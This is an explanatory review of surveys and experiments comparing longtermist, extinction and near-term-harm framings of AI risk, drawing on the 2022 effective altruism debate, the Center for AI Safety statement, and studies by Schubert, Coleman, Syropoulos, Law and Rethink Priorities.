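# Longtermist, Extinction and Near-Term Framings of AI Risk: What Message Tests and Surveys Show

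## The three framings and the claims to be tested

The phrase "AI risk" covers dangers ranging from a chatbot that gives a teenager harmful advice to a machine takeover that kills everyone. People who want others to take these dangers seriously frame their message by choosing which dangers to talk about and what reason to give for caring. Since 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs surveys and experiments, has compared framings by showing them to people and recording their reactions. Academic groups and campaign organisations have done the same. The framings they compare mostly emphasise future generations, the extinction of people alive now, or harms already under way.

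A future-generations framing bases the case for reducing AI risk on future people, including those in the far future. It grew out of longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, defined as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". He calls the view that it is *the* key moral priority strong longtermism. An extinction framing is a message that AI could kill everyone or end humanity, whether or not it mentions future generations. A near-term-harm framing concerns present or near-future harms, such as job loss, bias, misinformation or harm to children.

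Take a single danger, that companies build AI systems they cannot reliably control. A sample sentence for each framing might run:

- Future generations: "If we lose control of AI, the thousands of generations who could live after us may never get their chance."
- Extinction: "If we lose control of AI, it could kill every person now alive, your family included."
- Near-term harm: "Companies already sell AI they cannot fully control, and it is giving teenagers dangerous advice today."

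| | Future generations | Extinction | Near-term harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | People not yet born | Everyone alive | Particular groups, such as children or workers |
| When | The disaster may come soon; the loss runs on for centuries | Usually within the listener's lifetime | Now, or in the next few years |
| How badly | Humanity loses its whole future | Everyone dies | Anything from a lost job to a death |
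| How probably | Disputed, though a small chance can be enough when so much is at stake | Disputed, and the listener must think the chance worth worrying about | Certain where the harm has already happened; the dispute is about scale |

The four differences occur together. If readers respond more to the third sentence, the reason could be the children, the word "today", or simply that they believe it. Comparing whole sentences shows which one readers respond to most, but to learn why, a researcher needs versions that change one element at a time.

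"Existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so it covers more than extinction. Van der Merwe and Stafforini pointed out in April 2022, in issue #1 of their newsletter *Future Matters*, that the term already contains the longtermist idea, because "potential" refers to what humanity could become. "Global catastrophic risk" means a risk of disaster on a world scale, whether or not it could end humanity. A study that finds people dislike the words "existential risk" therefore does not show how they would react to the sentence "AI could kill everyone".

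### Extinction without future generations

The case for preventing extinction can be made without counting future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster would be bad. It could kill billions of people, and it could end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. From the deaths alone, they conclude that governments should do much more to prevent such catastrophes "even if future generations do not matter at all".

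Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of at most 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least five ninths of 1.85%. That is roughly 1% in the next ten years, or ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

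The figure depends on Ord's judgement, and more than half of it comes from AI, where Shulman and Thornley admit that the estimates are the most speculative. They also allow that the coming decade may be safer than later ones. Still, an extinction framing requires only a serious risk to living people, and a risk several times smaller would meet that requirement.

Someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to fear extinction from AI, but no clear reason to rank it above other causes. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) estimates what several kinds of work cost per present life saved. For AI, it assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut a 10% extinction risk by one hundredth, to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives in expectation for $3 billion, or $375 each. The estimate is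 $450 per human-life equivalent for animal welfare work and $4,500 per life for charities such as those that distribute malaria nets. Because these estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, Lifland considers the options about equal.

### The dispute of 2022

Lifland was responding to a half-year-long debate within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Parts of the movement had put major resources into reducing risks from AI and engineered pandemics, and its introductory courses often introduced those risks through moral philosophy.

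In February 2022 Neel Nanda, in *Post 45*, urged the movement to simplify its pitch to "Holy Shit, X-Risk", x-risk being short for existential risk. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, thought the pitch needed little more than two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Either is alarming on most moral views. Each further premise risks losing the listener, and the equal worth of people in the distant future is contested. Nanda himself did not really identify as a longtermist and cared significantly more about people now alive than about distant generations, yet he worked on AI safety full-time. But he had in mind an interested listener in a conversation of ten minutes or more, not a stranger reading two sentences in an online survey.

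The blogger Scott Alexander made much the same case that April in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those numbers, unaligned AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they know, and he thought it perverse to open with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000. He argued that leading with existential risk would also head off the complaint that the movement neglects those who suffer now, and would focus objections on the most pressing question, whether there is really a high chance that we all die soon. He thought longtermists and thoughtful people who plan only for the next century rarely disagree in practice about what to do. He made an exception for philosophers, who he thought should say what actually motivates them.

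MacAskill, who was then making the public case for longtermism with his book *What We Owe the Future*, replied under Alexander's post that the best message depends heavily on the person and the setting, and that it is "easy to get it wrong from the armchair". He noted that listeners to two similar podcasts may warm to different ideas, and that audiences react very differently to "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn", though the two mean nearly the same thing. He added that people immersed in a set of ideas forget what it is like to first encounter them. He cited early message tests by Rethink Priorities in support of longtermism, though another commenter read the same results as favoring messages about risk.

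MacAskill also argued on principle for promoting goals rather than means, because means go out of date. Someone who cuts back on meat for their health may eat less beef but more chicken. Someone drawn in only by fear of AI may decide that the risk is small compared with the benefits AI could bring to people alive today, and want it built faster. He himself leaned towards longtermism, and proposed that people promote both ideas and see how each caught on.

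Nanda answered that anyone who is going to work on AI risk must eventually accept the arguments about AI, so putting longtermism first only adds a step. He conceded that AI risk was probably harder to persuade people of than longtermism, and that longtermism might lead people to it.

Others in the thread described their own experiences, which conflicted. One commenter who often talked with newcomers found it much easier to interest them in longtermism than in the idea that AI might kill them personally. Another, who had spoken with many university students and organisers, heard serious reservations about longtermism as a philosophy but few about trying not to die in the next hundred years. A third noticed that many people treat a 1% risk as zero, and that persuading them otherwise can turn into an explanation of longtermism. None of them could know how the people they had put off would have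 responded to the other approach.

The exchange between Lifland and Alexander also concerned honesty. Lifland objected that a pitch based only on short-term effects is somewhat dishonest if the speaker's own reasons include the future. Alexander agreed that his own concern rested partly on a sense that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Message tests can't settle this objection, because a framing can be persuasive and still misrepresent why the speaker cares.

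Some organisations changed their language while the argument continued. *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* lists several that moved from talking about longtermism to talking about global catastrophic risks, including the funder Open Philanthropy, which renamed its longtermist community team. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, used the extinction framing in a one-sentence public statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

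The sentence has become the standard example of an extinction framing, and pollsters have since put it to the public. It doesn't mention future generations or explain how AI would kill anyone, and it gains some weight from listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The accompanying press release, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), includes a call to address harms "already being felt across the world", and a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), refers to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". People who came across the statement in the news may well have seen a mixture of framings, whereas survey respondents usually see only the sentence itself.

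### Five things "works better" can mean

Researchers at Rethink Priorities complained, in a funding proposal, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, that the debate had rested largely on "a priori speculation". They proposed experiments that would score popularity, persuasiveness, interest and dislike separately. The separation matters, because the people quarrelling in 2022 wanted different things from a message. Nanda wanted people to change careers, while MacAskill was also thinking of how a whole society sees its future. The claim that one framing works better than another can mean any of the following:

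1. People like it more, or think it a better message.
2. It leaves them more concerned about AI.
3. It raises their support for regulation.
4. It makes them act: sign, donate, write to a politician.
5. It brings people into the work as researchers, officials or organisers.

Liking is the easiest of these to measure, but it only weakly predicts the rest. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. One therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. With AI, a reader can like a sentence about her grandchildren and still think of AI as a handy tool.

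Concern need not turn into support for regulation either. A frightened person may distrust the regulator or think it is already too late. Expressing support in a survey takes one click, while acting on it takes an evening or some money. The same message can also affect these outcomes differently. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, a climate study, compared three messages about social norms with a control condition. None of the messages increased belief in climate change. One increased support for climate policy, and two made people more willing to share climate information on social media. Only one affected what people did. Its readers were more willing to share posts but planted fewer trees than the control group.

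That is a single study, and a much larger body of evidence points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* covers 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If message A beats message B on attitudes, it will tend to beat it on behaviour too. So if a message raises concern, that is some evidence that it will also prompt action. But this is only a tendency, and a message that people like may not change their behaviour.

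Recruitment differs most from the others because it depends on a few unusual people, while surveys report averages. If one message moved everyone slightly, and another had no effect on nearly everyone but persuaded one reader in a thousand to change career, the first would score higher in a survey of 2,000 people, which would include only about two of those career changers. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, favoured more recruiting on existential risk, but acknowledged that she knew of relatively few full-time workers on AI and biosecurity who had been drawn in by that framing alone. Because recruiters had led with effective altruism for most of a decade, her observation cannot show that leading with existential risk would have failed.

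### How an experiment tells messages apart

Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults and has a computer toss a coin to decide whether each one reads the extinction sentence or the near-term-harm sentence. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 100. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything the researcher forgot to ask about, so a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the sentences. Without random assignment, the comparison can mislead, because people who choose to read an essay about extinction were probably worried beforehand.

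This experiment can show which sentence left people more concerned, but not whether either sentence raised concern, since both might have lowered it. To find that out, the researcher needs a control group that answers the same questions after reading nothing or something unrelated. Researchers found the tree-planting result above only because they had a control group.

In a between-subjects design each person judges one sentence, while in a within-subjects design each person judges several. The within-subjects design needs fewer people, because a respondent who scores everything high does so for every sentence, and this cancels out when the sentences are compared. However, respondents see the contrast between sentences and may mark down one they would have accepted on its own. The order of the sentences can also affect the scores. A within-subjects study suits a writer choosing between drafts,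 but a between-subjects study is more realistic because people usually see one message at a time.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The most common, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If the extinction group averages 54, the near-term group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then *d* is 4/25, or 0.16. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the extinction group would be more concerned than a randomly chosen member of the near-term group about 55% of the time. This percentage, called the probability of superiority, would be 50% if the sentences made no difference.

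*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap between liberals and conservatives of *d* = 0.35 for belief in climate change and 0.27 for support for climate policy. It found no statistically significant gap in a tree-planting task among 51,224 people. These figures compare existing groups and don't measure the effect of any message, but they give a sense of scale. An effect as large as the gaps in belief and policy support would be a good result for one or two sentences about AI.

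A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 studies. In the invented experiment, with 500 people in each group, the four-point difference has an interval of about 1 to 7 points, so the extinction sentence probably did better, but its advantage could be trivial or useful. With 100 people in each group, the same difference would have an interval of about −3 to 11 points. That interval includes zero, and the study would be too small to tell a useful advantage from none. Reporting that the framings work equally well would be careless.

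## Whether thinking about future generations makes extinction seem worse

An experiment can isolate the effect of thinking about future generations by describing the same catastrophe to everyone and changing only what people think about as they judge it. Psychologists have run such experiments since 2019, but hardly any concern AI.

### Three outcomes and two gaps

The usual starting point is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly best and the death of everyone worst, and the question is which difference is greater. If deaths are what matter, it is the difference between peace and 99% dead, but if humanity's future matters more, it is the difference between 99% and 100%, because a few survivors could rebuild. Parfit held the second view and expected most people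 to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to 1,251 British adults. They replaced the war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80%, which makes recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked "no catastrophe" first and extinction last then said which gap was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the gap between 80% and 100%.

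Each participant saw one of five versions, chosen at random. The plain version gave only the death tolls. A second added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, namely that humanity could still have a long future if most people died but would have none if everyone did. In a third, humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression if it survived. The other two made the immediate harm less gripping. In one, zebras died instead of humans, and in the other, people became sterile instead of dying.

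Schubert and colleagues tested all five versions again with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
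|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | | |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | | |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. In Britain it raised the share by 27 percentage points (95% interval about 18 to 36), a large effect for a few sentences of text. These percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes differently, and excluding people after they have read different texts can distort a comparison. The exclusion makes little difference here. Among all British participants, the shares are 19% for the plain version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the utopia.

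Most people don't bring up humanity's lost future unprompted, but many give it weight once someone mentions it. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because sympathy for the victims keeps attention on the deaths. The zebra and sterility versions support this explanation less firmly than the reminder supports the main finding. The sterility result in the American sample could have been chance, and zebras differ from people in more ways than how much sympathy we feel for them. If the explanation is right, a writer who dwells on the reader's family dying may make the lost future harder to notice.

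The utopian version had the largest effect, but no honest message about AI can promise a world without depression. When Schubert and colleagues asked another 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity survived, the average answer was only slightly better than the present. The reminder's effect is therefore a better guide to what adding a line about future generations would do. Those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction worse, with a correlation of .51, so readers who are pessimistic about the future may respond less than the average suggests.

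Another limitation is that the measure records only which gap people think is greater, so they could change their answer without thinking any worse of extinction. People reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population might instead see that loss as less terrible. The experiment therefore shows only that thinking about the future makes extinction stand out more from lesser catastrophes.

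A funder choosing whether to prevent a disaster that would kill most people or one that would kill everyone needs a view on how much worse the second would be. Someone trying to get a neighbour to worry about AI doesn't need one, because a neighbour who thinks 80% dead is nearly as bad as 100% dead still has good reason to want both prevented. Of the 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad before anyone had mentioned the long-term future to them.

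### Bad, but not the first priority

People can think extinction is uniquely bad and still want the government to address other problems, such as health care, first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by how much society should prioritise them. On average, preventing extinction ranked sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

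In an earlier survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. It is easier to agree with that statement when no other issues are listed alongside it. A poll about AI extinction alone can produce a similar majority, but that wouldn't show that people rank AI extinction above other issues.

Respondents disagreed considerably about where to rank extinction. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73 places, the largest for any of the eight issues. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so the answers must have clustered towards the ends. Some respondents put extinction at or near the top while many others put it near the bottom, and hardly anyone may have held the lukewarm view that its sixth place suggests.

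Participants typically thought extinction was possible, but not likely enough to be the top priority. The median American in the earlier survey put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but Americans typically said it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority. Among 143 Chinese participants, the median estimate was 15% and the typical threshold was 40%. Coleman and colleagues collected these answers in 2022 and early 2023, and estimates may well have changed since.

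Two experiments tried to change people's priorities. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to all of humanity. As intended, considering the city first lowered the median answer for humanity, from 20% to 9.5%. But it barely changed how people would divide limited resources between reducing extinction risk and five current issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it. The interval for this difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so any real effect was small.

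In the second experiment, 568 Americans either took or skipped a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of an event by its stakes. The lesson also left priorities unchanged, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. Of those who took the lesson, 77% thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority, compared with 61% of those who skipped it, which was the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted.

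The two experiments undermine an assumption behind longtermist appeals, that people who come to see extinction as more serious will then give it more priority. The city comparison changed the standard people said they would apply, but they didn't apply it. The experiments don't show that a longtermist appeal would fail, because neither mentioned future generations, and AI appeared only in a list of examples with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics.

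People do seem to recognise longtermist reasons for thinking extinction bad. When Coleman and colleagues offered Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, they gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Only the last is about people alive at the time. A conference poster by Coleman and the same three co-authors, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, reports that people prefer a small humanity that lasts a long time, say one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. People may care that humanity continues as well as how many lives it contains, so an appeal to trillions of future lives could miss much of what readers value.

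### How far ahead people say they care

Surveys find a great deal of sympathy for future people. In The Conversation (2026), the psychologists Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos describe two surveys of 1,000 Americans in total. In one, respondents saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each 25 years long, and marked how far ahead people still deserve moral concern. The average was about 28 generations, or 700 years. In the other, respondents guessed that the average American would stop at about 21. The average of 28 would probably have been different if the list had ended after 10 generations or 500. The finding that people think others care less about future generations than they do themselves depends less on the length of the list.

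In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martinez and Winter (2022) surveyed more than 500 legal academics in English-speaking countries and more than 1,000 American adults. Both groups wanted the law to protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they thought it does now, and this held for both liberals and conservatives. Most of the academics (75%) also thought the law could predictably influence the world at least 100 years from now, and they answered similarly when asked about AI in particular, one of the few questions in this research specifically about AI. However, respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for the extra protection, and they could give every group on the list a high score.

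Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem of easy agreement when they built the seven-statement scale of concern for future people in *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence*. One statement, that people can act to improve the long-term future, is hard to reject. In an early version, people rated the statements for generations 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years away, with different people starting at different dates. Those who started with 100 years averaged 6.10 out of 7, and those who started with 10,000 years averaged 6.05. But when the people who started with 100 years later rated 10,000 years, their average fell to 5.52.

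This reflects the difference between between-subjects and within-subjects designs. People rate the distant future lower for being distant only when they can compare it with a nearer date. Most people see one message at a time, so a writer needn't worry that mentioning the year 12000 will put them off. But when nearly everyone gives a score of 6 out of 7, we learn little about what anyone would do.

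The final version avoids this by asking about 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years together, on a scale from 0 to 100. Roughly 20% of participants showed high concern at every distance. They are often described as already holding longtermist beliefs, but the researchers chose the cut-off (75 in the later studies), and agreeing with seven statements is a much weaker commitment than ranking the far future first.

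Concern for future people was much more strongly correlated with worry about some dangers than about others. In the early version, the correlation was .41 to .50 for climate change, .25 to .28 for pandemics, .23 to .25 for nuclear war, and under .2 for asteroids. Syropoulos and colleagues also asked about artificial general intelligence, but the main article gives no figure for it. Because the known correlations vary so much, a result about climate may not hold for AI.

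### Exercises that raise concern

Several experiments have tried to make people care more about the future, most of them by Syropoulos, Law and their colleague Liane Young. Their usual exercise comes from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Participants imagine that they are hiking when their glass bottle falls and shatters, and they hear a child coming down the path. They say whether they would pick up the pieces and explain why. They then read that it makes no difference whether the child gets hurt in a week or in a century, because "Harm is harm, whenever it occurs." After that, they read three longtermist principles, including that future lives have as much value as ours. Finally, they spend two or three minutes writing about what they could do for future generations.

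*The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) tested this exercise and three others on 2,135 people in a study of climate action. All four raised people's sense of responsibility to distant generations, but just one, the broken-glass exercise, raised donations to a tree-planting charity, and only slightly. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (2024), by the same three authors, used MacAskill's own material. Participants read four pages of his book or watched the first ten minutes of a lecture, then either rated how far the law should protect future people or divided a possible $10 prize between themselves and a charity, the Long-Term Future Fund.

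Fiore Law and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, also used the broken-glass example. They measured support for ten policies and institutions meant to protect future people, first on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and then in a sample weighted to match the American population. The table shows effects relative to a control group as Cohen's *d*. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from chance.

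| Exercise | Moral concern or belief | Further outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Broken glass, climate study | 0.63 | Donation to plant trees: 0.14 |
| Book pages | 0.21 | Support for legal protection: 0.06* |
| Lecture | 0.43 | Support for legal protection: 0.30 |
| Book pages and written reflection | 0.09* | Donation to the Long-Term Future Fund: 0.21 |
| Lecture, repeated | 0.21 | Donation to the Long-Term Future Fund: 0.19 |
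| Broken glass, Prolific | 0.21 | Support for future-generations policies: 0.21 |
| Broken glass, national sample | 0.32 | Support for future-generations policies: 0.06* |

Moral concern rose in six of the seven comparisons. Money and policy support rose less reliably, and usually by less. The national sample is the most informative because it was the closest to the general public. There, the exercise clearly raised concern but had no detectable effect on policy support. It may still have had one, since the interval around the estimate of 0.06 runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.18. When Fiore Law and colleagues pooled the two samples, they found a small positive effect of 0.13, but they had not planned to pool them, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test would be. With the book pages and written reflection, by contrast, donations rose although beliefs hardly moved, which fits poorly with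 the idea that people give because the argument has convinced them.

Critics of longtermism worry that concern for the future leaves less for people who are suffering now. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) examined this in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* by asking 1,588 Americans to divide 100 points of moral concern. After the broken-glass exercise, people gave more points to future generations and fewer to their own family, friends and acquaintances, whose share fell from 65.9 to 62.8. The share for strangers and people in need stayed at 10.7. This was a small shift in an imaginary budget, and real budgets work differently.

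### From a moral judgement to a message about AI

The experiments give less support than they appear to for the idea that a message will persuade people about AI if the thought behind it changes their moral judgement. One reason is that the main outcome closely resembles the material participants read. People who had just read that protecting future people is "our moral responsibility" then rated whether influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Some of the increase may be real conviction, and some may be participants giving the answer they thought was expected. Policy support and donations are less exposed to this problem, and the effects on them tended to be weaker.

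The participants also had to spend more time on the material than a campaign's audience would. Each page of MacAskill's book stayed on the screen for at least a minute, and people spent seven minutes on the four pages and nearly twelve on the lecture task, whereas someone who sees a campaign message can scroll past it in seconds. In the first study by Law and colleagues, one exercise asked people to write a speech as head of a committee for future generations. That group ended up with 28% of the sample, where equal groups would have had a third each, and Law and colleagues suspect that the demanding task drove people away, even though they were paid. Those who remained may have been more interested in the subject to begin with, which would make the exercise look more effective than it was.

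Schubert's reminder is short, but participants still never had to decide whether the danger was real, which is also a weakness of the longer exercises. In Schubert's scenario, the catastrophe happens and kills everyone. In the studies by Law and colleagues, the instructions for the concern scale told people to assume that humanity would survive for as long as a million years. People who read a message about AI get no such instructions. They may think extinction would be the worst thing imaginable and also think that a chatbot can't cause it, in which case more reasons to regret extinction will not change their minds about AI. A useful message for them would explain how AI could kill people, and none of these experiments tested such an explanation.

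The studies also didn't test the longtermist material against another message. In the longer studies, the control groups filled in a personality questionnaire or went straight to the questions. The lecture had more effect than the questionnaire, but we don't know whether it would have had more effect than a ten-minute lecture on how AI might kill everyone now alive, or one on teenagers harmed by chatbots. Schubert's comparison of the plain version with the reminder comes closest to testing extinction without and with future generations, but participants judged only how bad an unnamed catastrophe would be. A study could address the dispute directly by repeating that comparison with AI as the cause and measuring concern or policy support. Ideally, it would use a factorial design that varies the danger and the reason for caring separately.

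The best evidence linking this moral judgement to what people do with their lives comes from the 71 people in Schubert's study who considered existential risk the most important cause. Without any prompt, 86% of those who gave the usual ranking found extinction uniquely bad, nearly four times the share among the British public. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for working on extinction risks. But they recruited these people through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk, where arguments like Parfit's are common. Some may have joined because they already found extinction uniquely bad, and others may have come to that view after joining.

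## Which names and descriptions people like

People often see a name or one-line description before they hear an argument, and may decide from it whether to read on. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, a report on three pilot studies of names and short descriptions ("EA" is effective altruism). Participants rated how much they liked each one on a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal", so a score of 4 is neutral. David Moss, Rethink Priorities' principal research director, has since cited the results as showing that longtermism is "distinctively unpopular as a framing".

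The studies support that claim when it comes to what people like. They provide much less evidence about how to talk about AI risk, because most of the comparisons were between different ideas, and only one was between two ways of describing AI risk.

### Seven ideas side by side

The clearest figures come from a study of about 1,200 British adults. Rethink Priorities weighted their answers to match the population by age, education, 2024 vote and several other characteristics. Every participant rated the same seven items: longtermism, effective altruism, effective giving, global catastrophic risk reduction, AI safety, pandemic preparedness and climate change action. Each item had a name and a description of a sentence or two. Rethink Priorities also posted the full wording on the prediction site Manifold, under the question *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic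 risk reduction" more?* Three of the descriptions matter most here:

- Longtermism: the view that a key moral priority of our time is to change the long-term future for the better, even if that future is "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away".
- Global catastrophic risk reduction: a field that tries to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "dangerous technological developments that place civilization at risk".
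- AI safety: "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation."

Moss gave four of the average ratings in a comment under the report, along with the probability that AI safety would get a higher rating than each of the other three. The last column of the table shows those probabilities converted into standardised differences.

| Item | Average rating | Chance that AI safety rates higher | Standardised difference |
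|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% | 0.04 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% | 0.4 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% | 1.1 |

Participants liked pandemic preparedness about as much as the top two items, and effective altruism and climate change action about as much as effective giving. They liked longtermism much less than any of these. When they chose which topic they would most like to learn about, global catastrophic risk reduction came first, AI safety was close behind, and longtermism came last. Pandemic preparedness also did fairly poorly on this question, perhaps because people felt they had learned enough about pandemics from Covid-19.

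Longtermism's average of 4.75 is still three quarters of a point above neutral, so the British public mildly liked the idea, though they liked the other six more. All seven items are about helping people or preventing disasters, so longtermism's last place doesn't mean that people object to it. One reader of the report suggested adding something widely agreed to be mediocre, such as "Effective Lawnmowing", to show how bad the lower scores were. Moss agreed that such a comparison would help.

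### What the 78% means

The 78% is a probability of superiority, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn rating of AI safety is higher than a randomly drawn rating of longtermism. It can be converted to a gap between the average ratings if both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The difference between two random ratings, one from each set, then has a standard deviation √2 (about 1.41) times that of a single rating. Since 78% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.77 standard deviations above its average, the gap is 0.77 × 1.41, or about 1.1 standard deviations of a single rating.

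These assumptions are only roughly right. Ratings can't go above 7, so ratings that average 6 won't form a proper bell curve. The spreads also seem to differ. If a gap of 1.25 points is 1.1 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 1.15 points, but the same calculation for AI safety and effective giving, which were 0.35 points apart, gives only about 0.9. The most likely explanation is that people disagreed more about longtermism than about the other two.

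Moss also describes the 78% as the share of people who would rate AI safety above longtermism. If it refers to two ratings by the same person, converting it to a standardised difference has to account for people's tendency to like other items if they like one. With a correlation of .3 between the two ratings, for example, the standardised difference would be about 0.9. Either way, the difference is large, around three times the gap between liberals and conservatives in belief in climate change.

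Participants rated a moral view about the far future and, separately, the aim of making a technology safe. None of them read a case for AI safety based on people not yet born, so the difference between the ratings doesn't show how much support a message about AI would lose by mentioning future generations. It's hard to be against making a technology safe, and someone can like the idea without believing that AI might kill anyone. The description of AI safety doesn't mention extinction or any other harm, so its score of 6.00 doesn't show that an extinction framing is popular. Global catastrophic risk reduction scored almost as well with a description that doesn't mention AI.

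The within-subjects design probably also widened the gap, since longtermism might have seemed more attractive to someone who had not just read about preventing pandemics. Moss says researchers would need a between-subjects design to estimate how many people would be interested in each idea if they encountered it on its own.

### The word or the idea

Renaming longtermism won't help its supporters much if people dislike the idea and not just the word. To examine this, Rethink Priorities randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group of 690 rated only names, another of 696 rated only descriptions, and a third of 710 rated names and descriptions together. The nine items included longtermism, effective altruism, global priorities research and three phrases about risk. Another item, "positive action", was deliberately vague and pleasant, and was included for comparison.

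People rated most names lower when they saw them without a description, largely because more people gave neutral answers. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was still well liked without one, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did rather poorly, and "longtermism" did especially poorly. Adding descriptions made people more positive about almost everything except longtermism, which did badly in all three groups. It was also the item people most often chose as their least favourite and least often chose as their favourite.

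The word "longtermism" cannot be the whole problem, because the description did badly without it. Moss suggested that this may be because the description is abstract, names no concrete danger, and says outright that the effects may be hundreds or thousands of years away. He also thought the word itself might be unclear or sound like an ideology, as words ending in "-ism" often do.

Effective altruism is also an "-ism", but people liked it better than longtermism. Global priorities research, which tries to identify "the most pressing issues facing humanity", is about as abstract as longtermism and names no danger either, yet people warmed to it once they read the description. The "-ism", the abstract description and the lack of a named danger may each have made longtermism less popular, but none of them is enough on its own to explain why it came last.

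The distance in time is a more likely explanation, since no other description mentioned hundreds or thousands of years. That would fit the finding by Syropoulos and colleagues that people rate the distant future lower when they can compare it with something nearer. But longtermism was also the only item presented as a view about what matters morally. The others were fields or movements that do something useful, and people may prefer a helpful activity to a moral claim. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing one group the original sentence, a second group a version about grandchildren, and a third group a version without the words "moral priority".

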